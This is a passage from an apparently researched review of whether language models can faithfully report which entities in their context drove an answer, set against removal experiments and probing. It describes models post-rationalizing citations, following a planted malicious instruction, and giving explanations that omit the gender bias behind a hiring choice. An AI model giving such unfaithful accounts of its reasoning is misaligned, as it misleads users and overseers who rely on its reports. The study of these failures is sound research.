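# Can language models say which entities in their context drove an answer? Self-report compared with internal probing

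## What it means to ask which entities drove an answer

Entity attribution means working out which people, places, organisations or things in a text affected a language model's answer. The easiest method is to ask the model. This self-report, given in words or scores, may be wrong, so researchers compare it with what happens when they delete a name from the text and run the model again, and with what they can read from the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point to legal search and medical question answering as fields where misplaced trust does damage, because the documents are complex and simple fact-checking is hard.

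### The model, the text and the internal states

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. The context is the text that a user, or a search system working for the user, supplies with the question. An entity is a named or clearly identifiable person, place, organisation or thing that the context mentions. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without the context, such as the capital of Germany.

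The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. One entity can therefore occupy several positions in the input, and several more each time the text repeats it. The model turns each token into a long vector and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector for a token at a given layer is a hidden state.

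Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, combines information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. If the question comes after the context, the hidden states at a city's name in the context hold nothing about the question, while those at the end of the prompt can hold information about both the city and the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, cites evidence that attention weights are only weakly related to causal importance, so they are not a reliable guide to which entities mattered.

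A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some property. The linear form is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For entities, h could come from the tokens of a name and ŷ could be the probability that the answer depends on that entity. As Barez and colleagues stress, high accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model used it. A hidden state can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

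### Relevance and influence

Asking which entities drove an answer can mean asking which ones support it or which ones led the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, called finding the first kind of source corroborative attribution and finding the second contributive attribution, and complained that researchers in separate fields were using "attribution" for both. In their account, a contributive source is mostly a piece of training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, applied the same distinction to the context while building a method that scores parts of a text by deleting them.

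An entity is relevant if a sound justification of the answer depends on it, whether or not the model used it. An entity is influential if removing or replacing it changes the model's answer or the probability of that answer.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. The context reads: "Mara Lind founded Corvane in Tallinn. Her brother Oskar runs a bakery in Riga. Delph Systems bought Corvane in 2019." The question is where the firm that Delph Systems bought was founded. A justification has to mention Delph Systems to identify the firm, then Corvane, then Tallinn, but not the founder, Mara Lind.

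Suppose removal tests show that only removing Tallinn changes the answer. This can happen because the text mentions only one founding. A model that ignores the purchase and picks the only founding place in the text will still answer "Tallinn" after someone deletes Delph Systems or Corvane, and it will answer "Tartu" if Tartu replaces Tallinn. The answer is correct either way, but the tests suggest that the model may have taken a shortcut to it.

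An entity can also be influential without being relevant. If the model had misread the second sentence and answered "Riga", Riga would have influenced the answer even though no sound justification leads there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make the general point that a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes finds the passage that the model misread.

In a third pattern, an entity in the context is relevant but nothing in the context influences the answer, because the model answers from parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One supplied document states that it is Berlin, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that cites the first document may have taken the answer from it, or may have answered from training and then looked for a document that agreed,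 and the output is the same in both cases. They call the second behaviour post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it.

Real models do post-rationalize, at least when someone plants misleading text in their context. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger passage was still there. Planted words moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations in this way on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on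 web text. The rate was zero when nothing was planted.

These percentages count citations that a planted phrase can move, which is not quite the share of ordinary citations that misstate their source. Wallat and colleagues' figure of up to 57% for a larger model comes from the original version of the probe, which lacked the no-planting control. Both studies tested whole passages rather than individual entities. Entities, like passages, should sometimes support an answer without having produced it, but there is no reason to expect the same rates.

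Attributing an answer to entities is harder than attributing it to passages or sentences. In the example, deleting the first sentence would remove mentions of Mara Lind, Corvane and Tallinn together, so if the answer changed, we could not tell which one caused the change. Corvane also appears in a second sentence, so deleting only one of the two leaves it in the text.

A similar problem affects the most explicit rule for influence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) take a piece of information that points to a known answer, such as a user's suggestion, and rerun the model four times without it. They call the piece influential if the model originally gave that answer and gives it in at most one rerun. They call it non-influential if the model did not originally give that answer or gives it in at least three reruns. They don't score the remaining cases. The rule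 works for Tallinn, which is itself an answer, but not for Corvane, which is a link in the chain and points to no answer of its own. A test of entities therefore has to use a simpler criterion, which is whether the answer changed.

### Scoring a report

Suppose we ask the model which entities its answer was based on, and it names Mara Lind, Corvane and Tallinn. The context mentions six entities, not counting the year.

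| Entity | Relevant | Influential | Named in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Lind | no | no | yes |
| Corvane | yes | no | yes |
| Tallinn | yes | yes | yes |
| Oskar | no | no | no |
| Riga | no | no | no |
| Delph Systems | yes | no | no |

The targets are the entities that should be in the report. Depending on the question, these are the relevant entities or the influential ones.

- Precision = targets named ÷ all entities named
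- Recall = targets named ÷ all targets

For relevance, the self-report lists two of the three targets and one entity that is not a target, so precision and recall are both 2/3. For influence, the only target is Tallinn, so recall is 1 and precision is 1/3. The same list is therefore a moderately good justification of the answer, and a complete account of what changed it but with two extra entities. Readers need to know which targets a study used to interpret its precision and recall.

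A model makes an omission when it fails to name an entity that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when it names one that did not.

- Omission rate = influential entities not named ÷ all influential entities = 1 − recall
- False-attribution rate = non-influential entities named ÷ all non-influential entities
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − omission rate) + (1 − false-attribution rate)]

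Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on influential entities and the accuracy on non-influential ones. The report above omits no influential entities and falsely attributes the answer to two of the five non-influential ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 3/5) = 0.80.

Balanced accuracy averages the two rates because influential entities are usually rare. In the example, a model that named no entities would classify five of six correctly, for a plain accuracy of 0.83. Its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, because it would get every influential entity wrong and every other one right. A model that named every entity would make the opposite errors and score ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.50. Naming each entity at random with a fixed probability p also gives, on average, ½ × (p + 1 − p) = 0.50. Zhou and colleagues chose the measure because all three strategies score 0.50, which is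 therefore the baseline for their finding that eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions.

Balanced accuracy can be high in long texts even when most of the entities a model names are wrong. If a context has 100 entities, two of them influential, and a report names those two and ten others, the false-attribution rate is only 10/98 and balanced accuracy is about 0.95, yet ten of the twelve names are wrong. Precision reflects these errors, since it is only 1/6. But precision is undefined when a model names nothing, and recall is undefined when no entity was influential, so studies often pool items over many questions before computing these measures.

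### Plausible reports and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness (whether an explanation matches what the answer depended on) separately from plausibility (whether it convinces people). *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's related warning not to confuse a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task, which exists independently of how any model decided.

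If the model in the example had reported "Delph Systems, Corvane and Tallinn", a careful reader would have been satisfied, because those three entities are the justification the question calls for. But only Tallinn influenced the answer, so the report's precision would have been 1/3. Reporting "Tallinn" alone would have matched the removal tests perfectly but looked incomplete. People who grade self-reports by whether they make sense will therefore reward the report that hides the shortcut. A model that answered "Riga" and named Riga would have given a faithful report of a wrong answer, though not a faithful citation under Wallat and colleagues' stricter definition, which also requires the cited source to support the answer.

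*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Removal tests are one such proxy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that by "non-influential" they mean no measured change in the answer. The model in the example might have worked through Delph Systems and Corvane, then fallen back on the only founding place left in the text once someone deleted them. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since a single counterexample can disprove it for almost any method, and they ask for measures of degree. Error rates over many questions are one such measure.

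### Kinds of evidence

Removal experiments test whether the answer changes when an entity is removed, and the results serve as labels for influence. Direct questions show what a model reports without help. Aided questions, which add an entity list, worked examples or a request to reason first, show how much of the error better prompting can remove. Training on the removal labels tests whether a model can learn to report more accurately than it does by default.

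Probes show what the hidden states contain about an entity. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have interpreted good probe performance in several ways, including as a sign of a representation's quality or of how easily information can be extracted from it. Neither interpretation means that the model uses the information.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by intervening on it. In the simplest kind of intervention, activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and watches the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which lead to "Paris" and "Rome". If a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run, placed at the same layer in the Colosseum run, turns "Rome" into "Paris", then changing that state was sufficient to change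 the answer. For the invented example, a researcher could run the model again with Tartu in place of Tallinn, then copy over the hidden states at the city's name, one layer at a time, to find the layers at which the answer still depends on them.

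## Removal experiments that establish what an answer depended on

Removal tests provide the labels used to judge a self-report. Researchers use "source" to mean any part of the context they delete or replace. A source can be a document, a sentence or a word. For entity attribution, it would be an entity with all its mentions.

### Leave-one-out removal

The simplest experiment removes one source at a time. The model does not have to write a new answer each time, because a researcher can hold the original answer fixed and measure how probable it is under the altered context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a source sᵢ as

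τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the response, Q the question and C the context. If deleting "Tallinn" from the text about Corvane lowers the probability of the answer "Tallinn" from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is ln(0.90/0.30) ≈ 1.10. A score of zero means that the deletion made no difference. A negative score means that the answer became more probable, as can happen when the source favoured a rival answer.

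Removing part of the context can change an answer's probability without changing the answer, so a researcher who wants yes-or-no labels has to choose a threshold. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as mattering to a response only if removing it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two.

Leave-one-out needs one run per source plus one for the full context. That is seven runs for the six entities in the Corvane text, but hundreds for a long report, so Liu, Kandpal and Raffel looked for approximations that take less compute.

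### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues built, deletes many sources at once and works out their separate effects afterwards.

1. Split the context into d sources. Most of their experiments used sentences.
2. Draw a random vector v of d zeros and ones, so that each source has an even chance of staying, and delete the sources marked zero.
3. Record f(v), the probability of the original response given what is left, and convert it to log-odds: g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. Log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability confined between 0 and 1.
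4. Repeat n times with new random vectors.
5. Fit g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The weight wⱼ is the attribution score of source j, which estimates how much including that source raises the log-odds of the response. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which fits the finding that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also reduces the number of runs needed. For one 98-sentence context, 32 runs were enough, while leave-one-out would have taken 99.

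Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. They deleted the top-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also deleted random sets of sources and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the resulting probabilities. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and attention weights. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each source on its own, so no method can beat it at finding the single source whose removal matters most, and any advantage over it comes from removing several sources together. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini. AT2, a later method, learns to estimate removal effects from attention.

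When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite gave that instruction the top score more than 95% of the time. This is about as clear a test case as one could design, because nothing else in the context would produce the response.

### When two sentences name the same city

Removal works less well when the context repeats a fact. Suppose the context contains sentence A, "Mara Lind founded Corvane in Tallinn", and later sentence B, "Corvane began in Tallinn". The probabilities below are invented.

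| Sentence A | Sentence B | Probability of "Tallinn" | Log-odds | Log-odds from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.90 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| kept | deleted | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| deleted | kept | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| deleted | deleted | 0.10 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Deleting both sentences makes the answer far less likely, so the answer did depend on the text. Leave-one-out deletes only one sentence at a time and gives each a score of zero, which wrongly suggests that the answer came from somewhere else.

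ContextCite does better, since some of its random deletions remove A and B together. Without the penalty, the best linear fit to the four rows gives each sentence a weight of 2.2, the average log-odds with the sentence (2.2) minus the average without it (0). If only one sentence named the city, it would get 4.4, so the method detects the dependence but divides the weight between A and B. The fit is also rather poor, predicting a probability of 0.75 when one sentence is missing, where the true figure is 0.90.

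Each copy's weight shrinks further as the number of copies grows. With m copies, a given copy matters only in the runs that delete all the others, which are a fraction 1/2^(m−1) of the total. Its weight is then 4.4/2^(m−1), or 1.1 with three copies and about 0.3 with five. If each mention of an entity counts as a separate source, the entity that the text repeats most often can therefore look unimportant. Deleting all mentions together solves this for exact repeats of a name, but not for a paraphrase such as "the Estonian capital".

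Removing a fact from one place can fail to show that an answer depended on it, because documents sometimes repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that about a fifth of the questions they sampled from a long-document benchmark had a second copy of a required fact outside the annotated location. For questions with such copies, they masked either the annotated location or every location. Across four models, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct after the single mask and 20–53% after the full one. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct after the single mask but not the full one, so testing one location would have missed their dependence on the fact. The 56% came from Qwen3-4B, the only model that read plain text instead of page images. There were only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because they contained copies, so the figures show how badly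 single removal can fail in such cases, not how often it fails in general.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text model. When the block of text with the annotated fact had copies, it received about a third of the score that such a block received without them. All the copies together received about the same score as a single block without copies. This is close to what the arithmetic above predicts for two or three copies.

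Finding all the copies is difficult. When the researchers masked every block that contained the key name or number, answers mostly disappeared, but only 27% of the extra blocks this masked were copies. Searching for an entity's name will likewise turn up sentences unrelated to the question.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite approach and score a source by the information it gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. Two exact duplicates therefore each score zero, which they consider a virtue because repetition should not inflate importance. But in their own example, a traveller gets the same directions from two people, and they want to credit the first speaker, whereas their formula credits neither. They also claim that adding a redundant source leaves the scores of the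 original sources unchanged, which cannot be right when the new source duplicates an original, because both then score zero. Their score would be a poor reference for self-reports, since a model that named Tallinn would be marked wrong.

An answer is *overdetermined* when more than one part of the input would have been enough to produce it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, describes a rule for two inputs that identifies such cases. The rule compares the model's answer to each input alone with its answer to both together. If only one input alone gives the joint answer, that input was decisive. If both do, either was sufficient, and if neither does, the model needed both. The rule would label sentences A and B "either sufficed", which is more informative than a pair of zeros. It is harder to apply to entities, because a name on its own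 provides very little context.

### Deleting an entity or swapping it

Deleting "Tallinn" from sentence A leaves the sentence ending on a preposition, whereas replacing the name with "Tartu", a city in the same country, leaves ordinary text. If the answer then changes to "Tartu", that is good evidence that the model takes its answer from that position.

Deletion and swapping can give different results. Deletion tests whether the model can still reach its answer without the entity, while swapping tests whether the answer changes with the entity. If a context says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a model that learned this fact in training will probably still answer "Paris" after the city's name is deleted, but it may answer "Rome" if the context places the tower there instead. A self-report that the name "Paris" influenced the answer would then be correct according to the swap and false according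 to the deletion, so a study that compares self-reports with removal tests has to state which test it used.

Swapping is trickier for entities that link one fact to another. In the original Corvane text, Delph Systems bought Corvane, and Mara Lind founded Corvane in Tallinn. If a researcher changes "Corvane" to "Belvane" in both places, the facts remain linked, and a model that follows the link will still answer "Tallinn". This tests whether the model depends on that particular name. Changing only one mention breaks the link and tests whether the model depends on it, so this is the better test of a self-report that names Corvane as a step in the reasoning.

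### Answers the model already knows

A fact that a model learned in training acts like another copy that no edit to the context can delete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by controlling what the model knew. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held out a second. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages, three from each collection. They then ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on each model before and after fine-tuning.

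Three of the methods score a passage by its effect on the probability of the response, and their scores shifted downwards after fine-tuning. The rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the methods, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.31 (the sum of 0.5^d × d/6 for d from 1 to 6), so the least consistent methods were close to chance. Some of that inconsistency may come from noise rather than new knowledge. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable when they changed nothing except the number of runs, from 64 to 128.

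The context also contained redundant information. For Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, the passage that ContextCite ranked first alone recovered 57% of the accuracy that the full context added. Removing it reduced that gain by only 7%, because the other passages compensated for its absence.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned, reasoning that a low score means the knowledge is in the weights. The best accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This is not very surprising, because a low score can also mean that the passage didn't help with the question, and the labels recorded only which collection a passage came from, not whether the answer used it.

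They call low scores for supporting passages unfaithful because they count a passage as contributing if it carries knowledge that the answer needs, which is a test of relevance rather than influence. If deleting a passage changed nothing, zero is the right score for its influence, but that doesn't mean the passage was irrelevant. Their practical warning still holds, and standard tests of attribution methods miss the problem because they also rely on removal. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's scores had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with the effects of random deletions on three ordinary datasets.

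In the earlier example of Germany's capital, a deletion test may mark a model wrong for reporting that it relied on Berlin. Researchers who want to test reports about the context are better off using facts that the model could not have learned in training.

### Influence without relevance

Irrelevant entities can gain some influence just by being in the context. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a fact on the same topic, a fact on an unrelated topic or a single random word in front of a factual question. In all three conditions, words from the context became more probable as answers than they were without it, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Putting "Promotion" in front of a question about the colour of mangoes, for example, raised the probability of the answer "Promotion". The researchers call this contextual entrainment and found that it largely went away when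 they switched off 3–10% of the model's attention heads.

The probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, but mostly from starting values between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the rise would seldom change the answer. Related facts are more likely to change it. When a sentence placing Iraq in Asia came before the question, Llama-3.1-8B gave "Asia" a higher probability than "Europe" as the continent of Greece.

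*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) measured how true but irrelevant statements change a model's preference for the correct answer over a distracting one. For example, a prompt might state the capital of Japan before asking for the capital of China. In 75.5% of 2,280 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B initially favoured the correct answer and the extra sentence reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits (the model's raw scores for each word). The mean reduction was 3.86 logits, which divides the odds of "Beijing" against "Tokyo" by about 47. A model with a large enough initial lead will still answer correctly, so these figures measure the shift in preference and not the error rate.

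If any change in probability counts as influence, entrainment could make almost every name in a context influential, and a self-report that left out the irrelevant names would be counted as having many omissions. Labels that require a changed answer, or a large enough change in probability, avoid this problem. Entrainment also affects swaps, because a replacement name gains some probability merely by appearing in the text. Niu and colleagues found that false statements raised the probability of their answer words more than true statements did. When "Tartu" replaces "Tallinn" and the answer changes to match, part of the effect may be due to Tartu's presence, so the swap may overstate how much Tallinn mattered in the original run.

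The right entities can drive an answer for the wrong reasons. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They suspected that models used three cues as shortcuts: the order in which the question mentions the entities, how popular each entity is, and how closely its name is associated with words such as "longest". Because famous rivers tend to be long, the team built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numerical estimates. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one, so a ratio of 1 means that the cue had no effect.

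Mention order was the strongest shortcut in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. Popularity had ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.25, and word association 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the models' own estimates of the numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models, but in most of the small and mid-sized models these estimates mattered less than mention order. In the smallest models, a simple regression on these surface cues predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did.

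Deleting one river could not have revealed these cues, because it leaves nothing to compare. Reversing the order of the names does reveal them, without changing the entities or the facts. A self-report that named both rivers would list every entity but wouldn't explain why the model chose one over the other. The models in this study were given no supporting text, so the results don't show how strong these cues are when a document states the lengths. They do suggest that the replacement in a swap test should be about as well known as the original and appear in the same position. Otherwise the swap changes popularity along with identity.

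### What removal cannot show

Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact, and the model answers "Tallinn" with both in the text. It may have used A, B or both. In all three cases, deleting A alone leaves the probability of "Tallinn" at 0.90, and deleting both sentences lowers it to 0.10. As Yuan and colleagues point out, no combination of masks can reveal which copy the model used. Removal can establish that the answer depends on the fact, but it cannot check a self-report that credits sentence A in particular.

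Removing words creates another kind of uncertainty because it can damage the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reviews the concern that text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training, so that the model's behaviour on it is weak evidence of how it handled the full text. For instance, deleting "Mara Lind" from the Corvane text leaves "her brother Oskar" with nobody for "her" to refer to. The answer might then change because Mara Lind is missing or because the passage no longer makes sense.

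One check is to delete something of the same size at random. When Yuan and colleagues masked random lines, 3.7–10.1% of answers changed, far fewer than the 41–56% that depended on a repeated fact. Even a small rate of damage could be serious when testing entities. If a context has 100 entities, two of them influential, and 5% of the other deletions change the answer only by spoiling the text, the test will wrongly label about five entities as influential and correctly label two.

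Experimenters can also change the token vectors instead of the words. Huang and Chan build on a method that randomly sets some input tokens' vectors to zero, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores, and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. They found that the original version favoured attribution methods with high average scores because these kept more of the text. They corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share. Zeroed vectors probably didn't occur in the model's training either, so this approach may reduce the problem without removing it.

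One variant of the removal experiment also freezes the attention weights at their values from the original run. If sentences A and B both identify the city a question asks about, a model that loses A can ordinarily shift its attention to B and still recover the city. Freezing the weights prevents this shift, so the change in output depends mainly on how much the original run drew on the deleted words. This partly separates A's contribution from B's, but it requires access to the model's internal computation as well as its text.

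## What models report when asked directly

A researcher can ask a model which parts of a text support an answer, or which parts the model's own answer depended on. Large instruction-tuned models are good at finding support when one sentence is enough, and much worse when they have to combine several. The leading models score between chance and modestly above chance at identifying what their own answers depended on.

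### Sentences that support an answer

In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) measured how well models not trained for the task find the sentences that support an answer, as a baseline for small models they trained themselves. They gave each model the context with its sentences numbered, the question and its answer, and asked for the numbers of only the sentences with "explicit information needed to answer the question directly". The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it included no worked examples.

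The prompt supplies the answer that the model marks up, so the model may not have used any of the sentences to reach it. This is therefore not really a self-report. The reference labels are evidence sentences that come with the datasets, so the scores measure only relevance.

SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and the evidence for each answer is clear and found in a single sentence. HotpotQA questions require the model to link several sentences, sometimes from different articles, and the context includes related articles that don't help. QuAC and CoQA contain conversations, whose questions the team rewrote to stand alone. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as percentages.

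| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 1B | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Llama 8B | 82.6 | 51.0 | 75.6 | 64.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 91.8 | 46.8 | 83.5 | 72.6 |
| Llama 70B | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |

Larger models generally did better, but with the conversational questions in their original form, Llama 8B beat Llama 70B on two further datasets, by 89.6 to 83.9 and by 84.1 to 83.5.

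The low HotpotQA scores reflect two different failures. Llama 70B named only about 43 sentences for every 100 it should have named, though most of them were right (87.6% precision, 37.5% recall). Llama 8B found more of the evidence (52.9% recall), but about half of the sentences it named were wrong. The prompt may partly explain the low recall, since a sentence that only identifies the thing in question doesn't answer the question "directly". Higher recall is possible, though, because a 1-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task reached 69.4%, with slightly higher precision than Llama 70B.

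In the Corvane example, a model that selects sentences the way Llama 70B does would probably pick "Mara Lind founded Corvane in Tallinn" and leave out the sentence about the purchase. A list of entities based on that selection would omit Delph Systems, which appears only in the purchase sentence, and include Mara Lind, who is in the right sentence but not relevant. Good sentence selection therefore doesn't guarantee good entity selection, and the entities most likely to be left out are the ones that link one fact to another.

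Poorly chosen highlights can be worse than none. Radevski and colleagues asked twelve people to judge whether answers were correct, with and without highlighted evidence. The participants were right 84.1% of the time with no highlights and 77.3% of the time with highlights chosen by the untrained Llama 1B. Twelve people are too few to establish the difference, but a highlight in the wrong place could plausibly mislead a reader.

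### Words that a model calls important

The first studies of influence asked models about single words, usually in film reviews. The models they tested are now old, and the studies are useful mainly for the measurement problems they encountered.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews. They asked it to classify each sentence as positive or negative, state its confidence between 0 and 1, and score every word from −1 to 1. They asked for the scores before the classification in one version of the prompt and after it in another. In two more versions, they asked only for the most important words, up to about a fifth of the sentence.

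Huang and colleagues compared these self-reports with two removal methods. Occlusion leaves out one word at a time. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does with sentences. They then deleted the words that each method ranked highest and checked whether the verdict flipped. When ChatGPT gave its verdict first and then listed words, deleting those words flipped 31% of verdicts. Deleting LIME's top words also flipped 31%, while deleting the top words from occlusion flipped 17%. LIME needed an average of 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence, whereas the self-report came with the answer, so they suggested self-report as a substitute.

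The three methods got similar scores even though they disagreed strongly about which words mattered, which suggests that the tests could not distinguish a good list from a mediocre one. ChatGPT's token probabilities were not available, so the researchers had to use its stated confidence, which rarely changed when they deleted a single word. They also had no randomly chosen words to compare against.

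Both scoring prompts defined −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive, so ChatGPT could give "wonderful" a high score just from knowing what the word means, without any access to what had driven its verdict. The scores were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.7 different values per sentence when it scored before deciding, and 5.7 when it scored afterwards.

Asking for a report also seemed to change the answers. ChatGPT was right 92% of the time when it gave only an answer, 85–88% when it also scored every word, and 80–83% when it listed important words. The test used 100 sentences, so the smaller gaps could be noise. A study that collects the answer and the report together should check whether the model gives the same answer when it isn't asked for a report.

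In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) used three small open models whose internal values they could inspect, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models classified 200 food recall titles by hazard type and 200 film review excerpts by sentiment. The researchers then asked the models which phrases had most influenced each decision. They compared the replies with phrases that people had marked and with measures based on attention weights and gradients. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. They also masked words, a fifth of the text at a time, from most to least important and in the reverse order, to see when the classification changed.

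The phrases that the models named could agree well with those that people had marked, but they did not fully reflect how the models made their decisions. This pattern is what one would expect if a model names the phrase it judges *ought* to matter, though disagreement with attention or gradients would be weak evidence by itself, since those measures are imperfect too. The models also classified the food recalls poorly, with F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.36, so many of their reports there explained wrong answers.

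Randl and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to reverse its decision by changing as few words of the text as possible. For a negative review that ended "Alas, these are only hints", Llama 3 replaced the ending with a claim that these were more than hints. Anyone can test such a report by running the model on the new text. The researchers found that these edits could be highly faithful and close to the original, but each one needed checking. A researcher could apply the same method to entities by asking the model which name to change, and to what, to get a different answer, and then running it on the changed text.

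Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) included word removal in their test of self-reports in *Are self-explanations from large language models faithful?* As Randl and colleagues describe the test, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models had to list important words, propose edits that would change a classification, and produce copies of the text with the important words masked. If a model still gives the same classification for its own masked copy, the masked words were not needed. Faithfulness depended heavily on both the model and the dataset, so a result from one pairing is weak evidence about another.

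Deleting the words that a model names shows whether those words mattered as a group. Finding out which of them had no effect, or whether the model left out something just as important, requires testing every candidate word, including those the model didn't name.

### Concepts that explanations mention or leave out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested every candidate, using concepts instead of words. A concept is a piece of information that can take different values, such as the ages of two job applicants. Concepts are closer to entities than single words are, because an entity is often the value of a concept. For example, Tallinn is the value of the concept "the city where Corvane began".

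In one study's opening example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and each had a couple of good traits. Across 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose A, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender, though they cited traits and skills in about 85% of cases and age in 62–72%.

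Two numbers describe each concept. The causal concept effect measures how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept's value changes:

CE = average over alternative values of Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the edit, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If swapping the genders is the only edit, the effect of gender in the nurse example is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

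The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. It is zero for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the Pearson correlation, across all its concepts, between each concept's actual effect on the answer and its explanation-implied effect. The score is near 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they mention the least influential concepts most often.

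In practice, the method works as follows.

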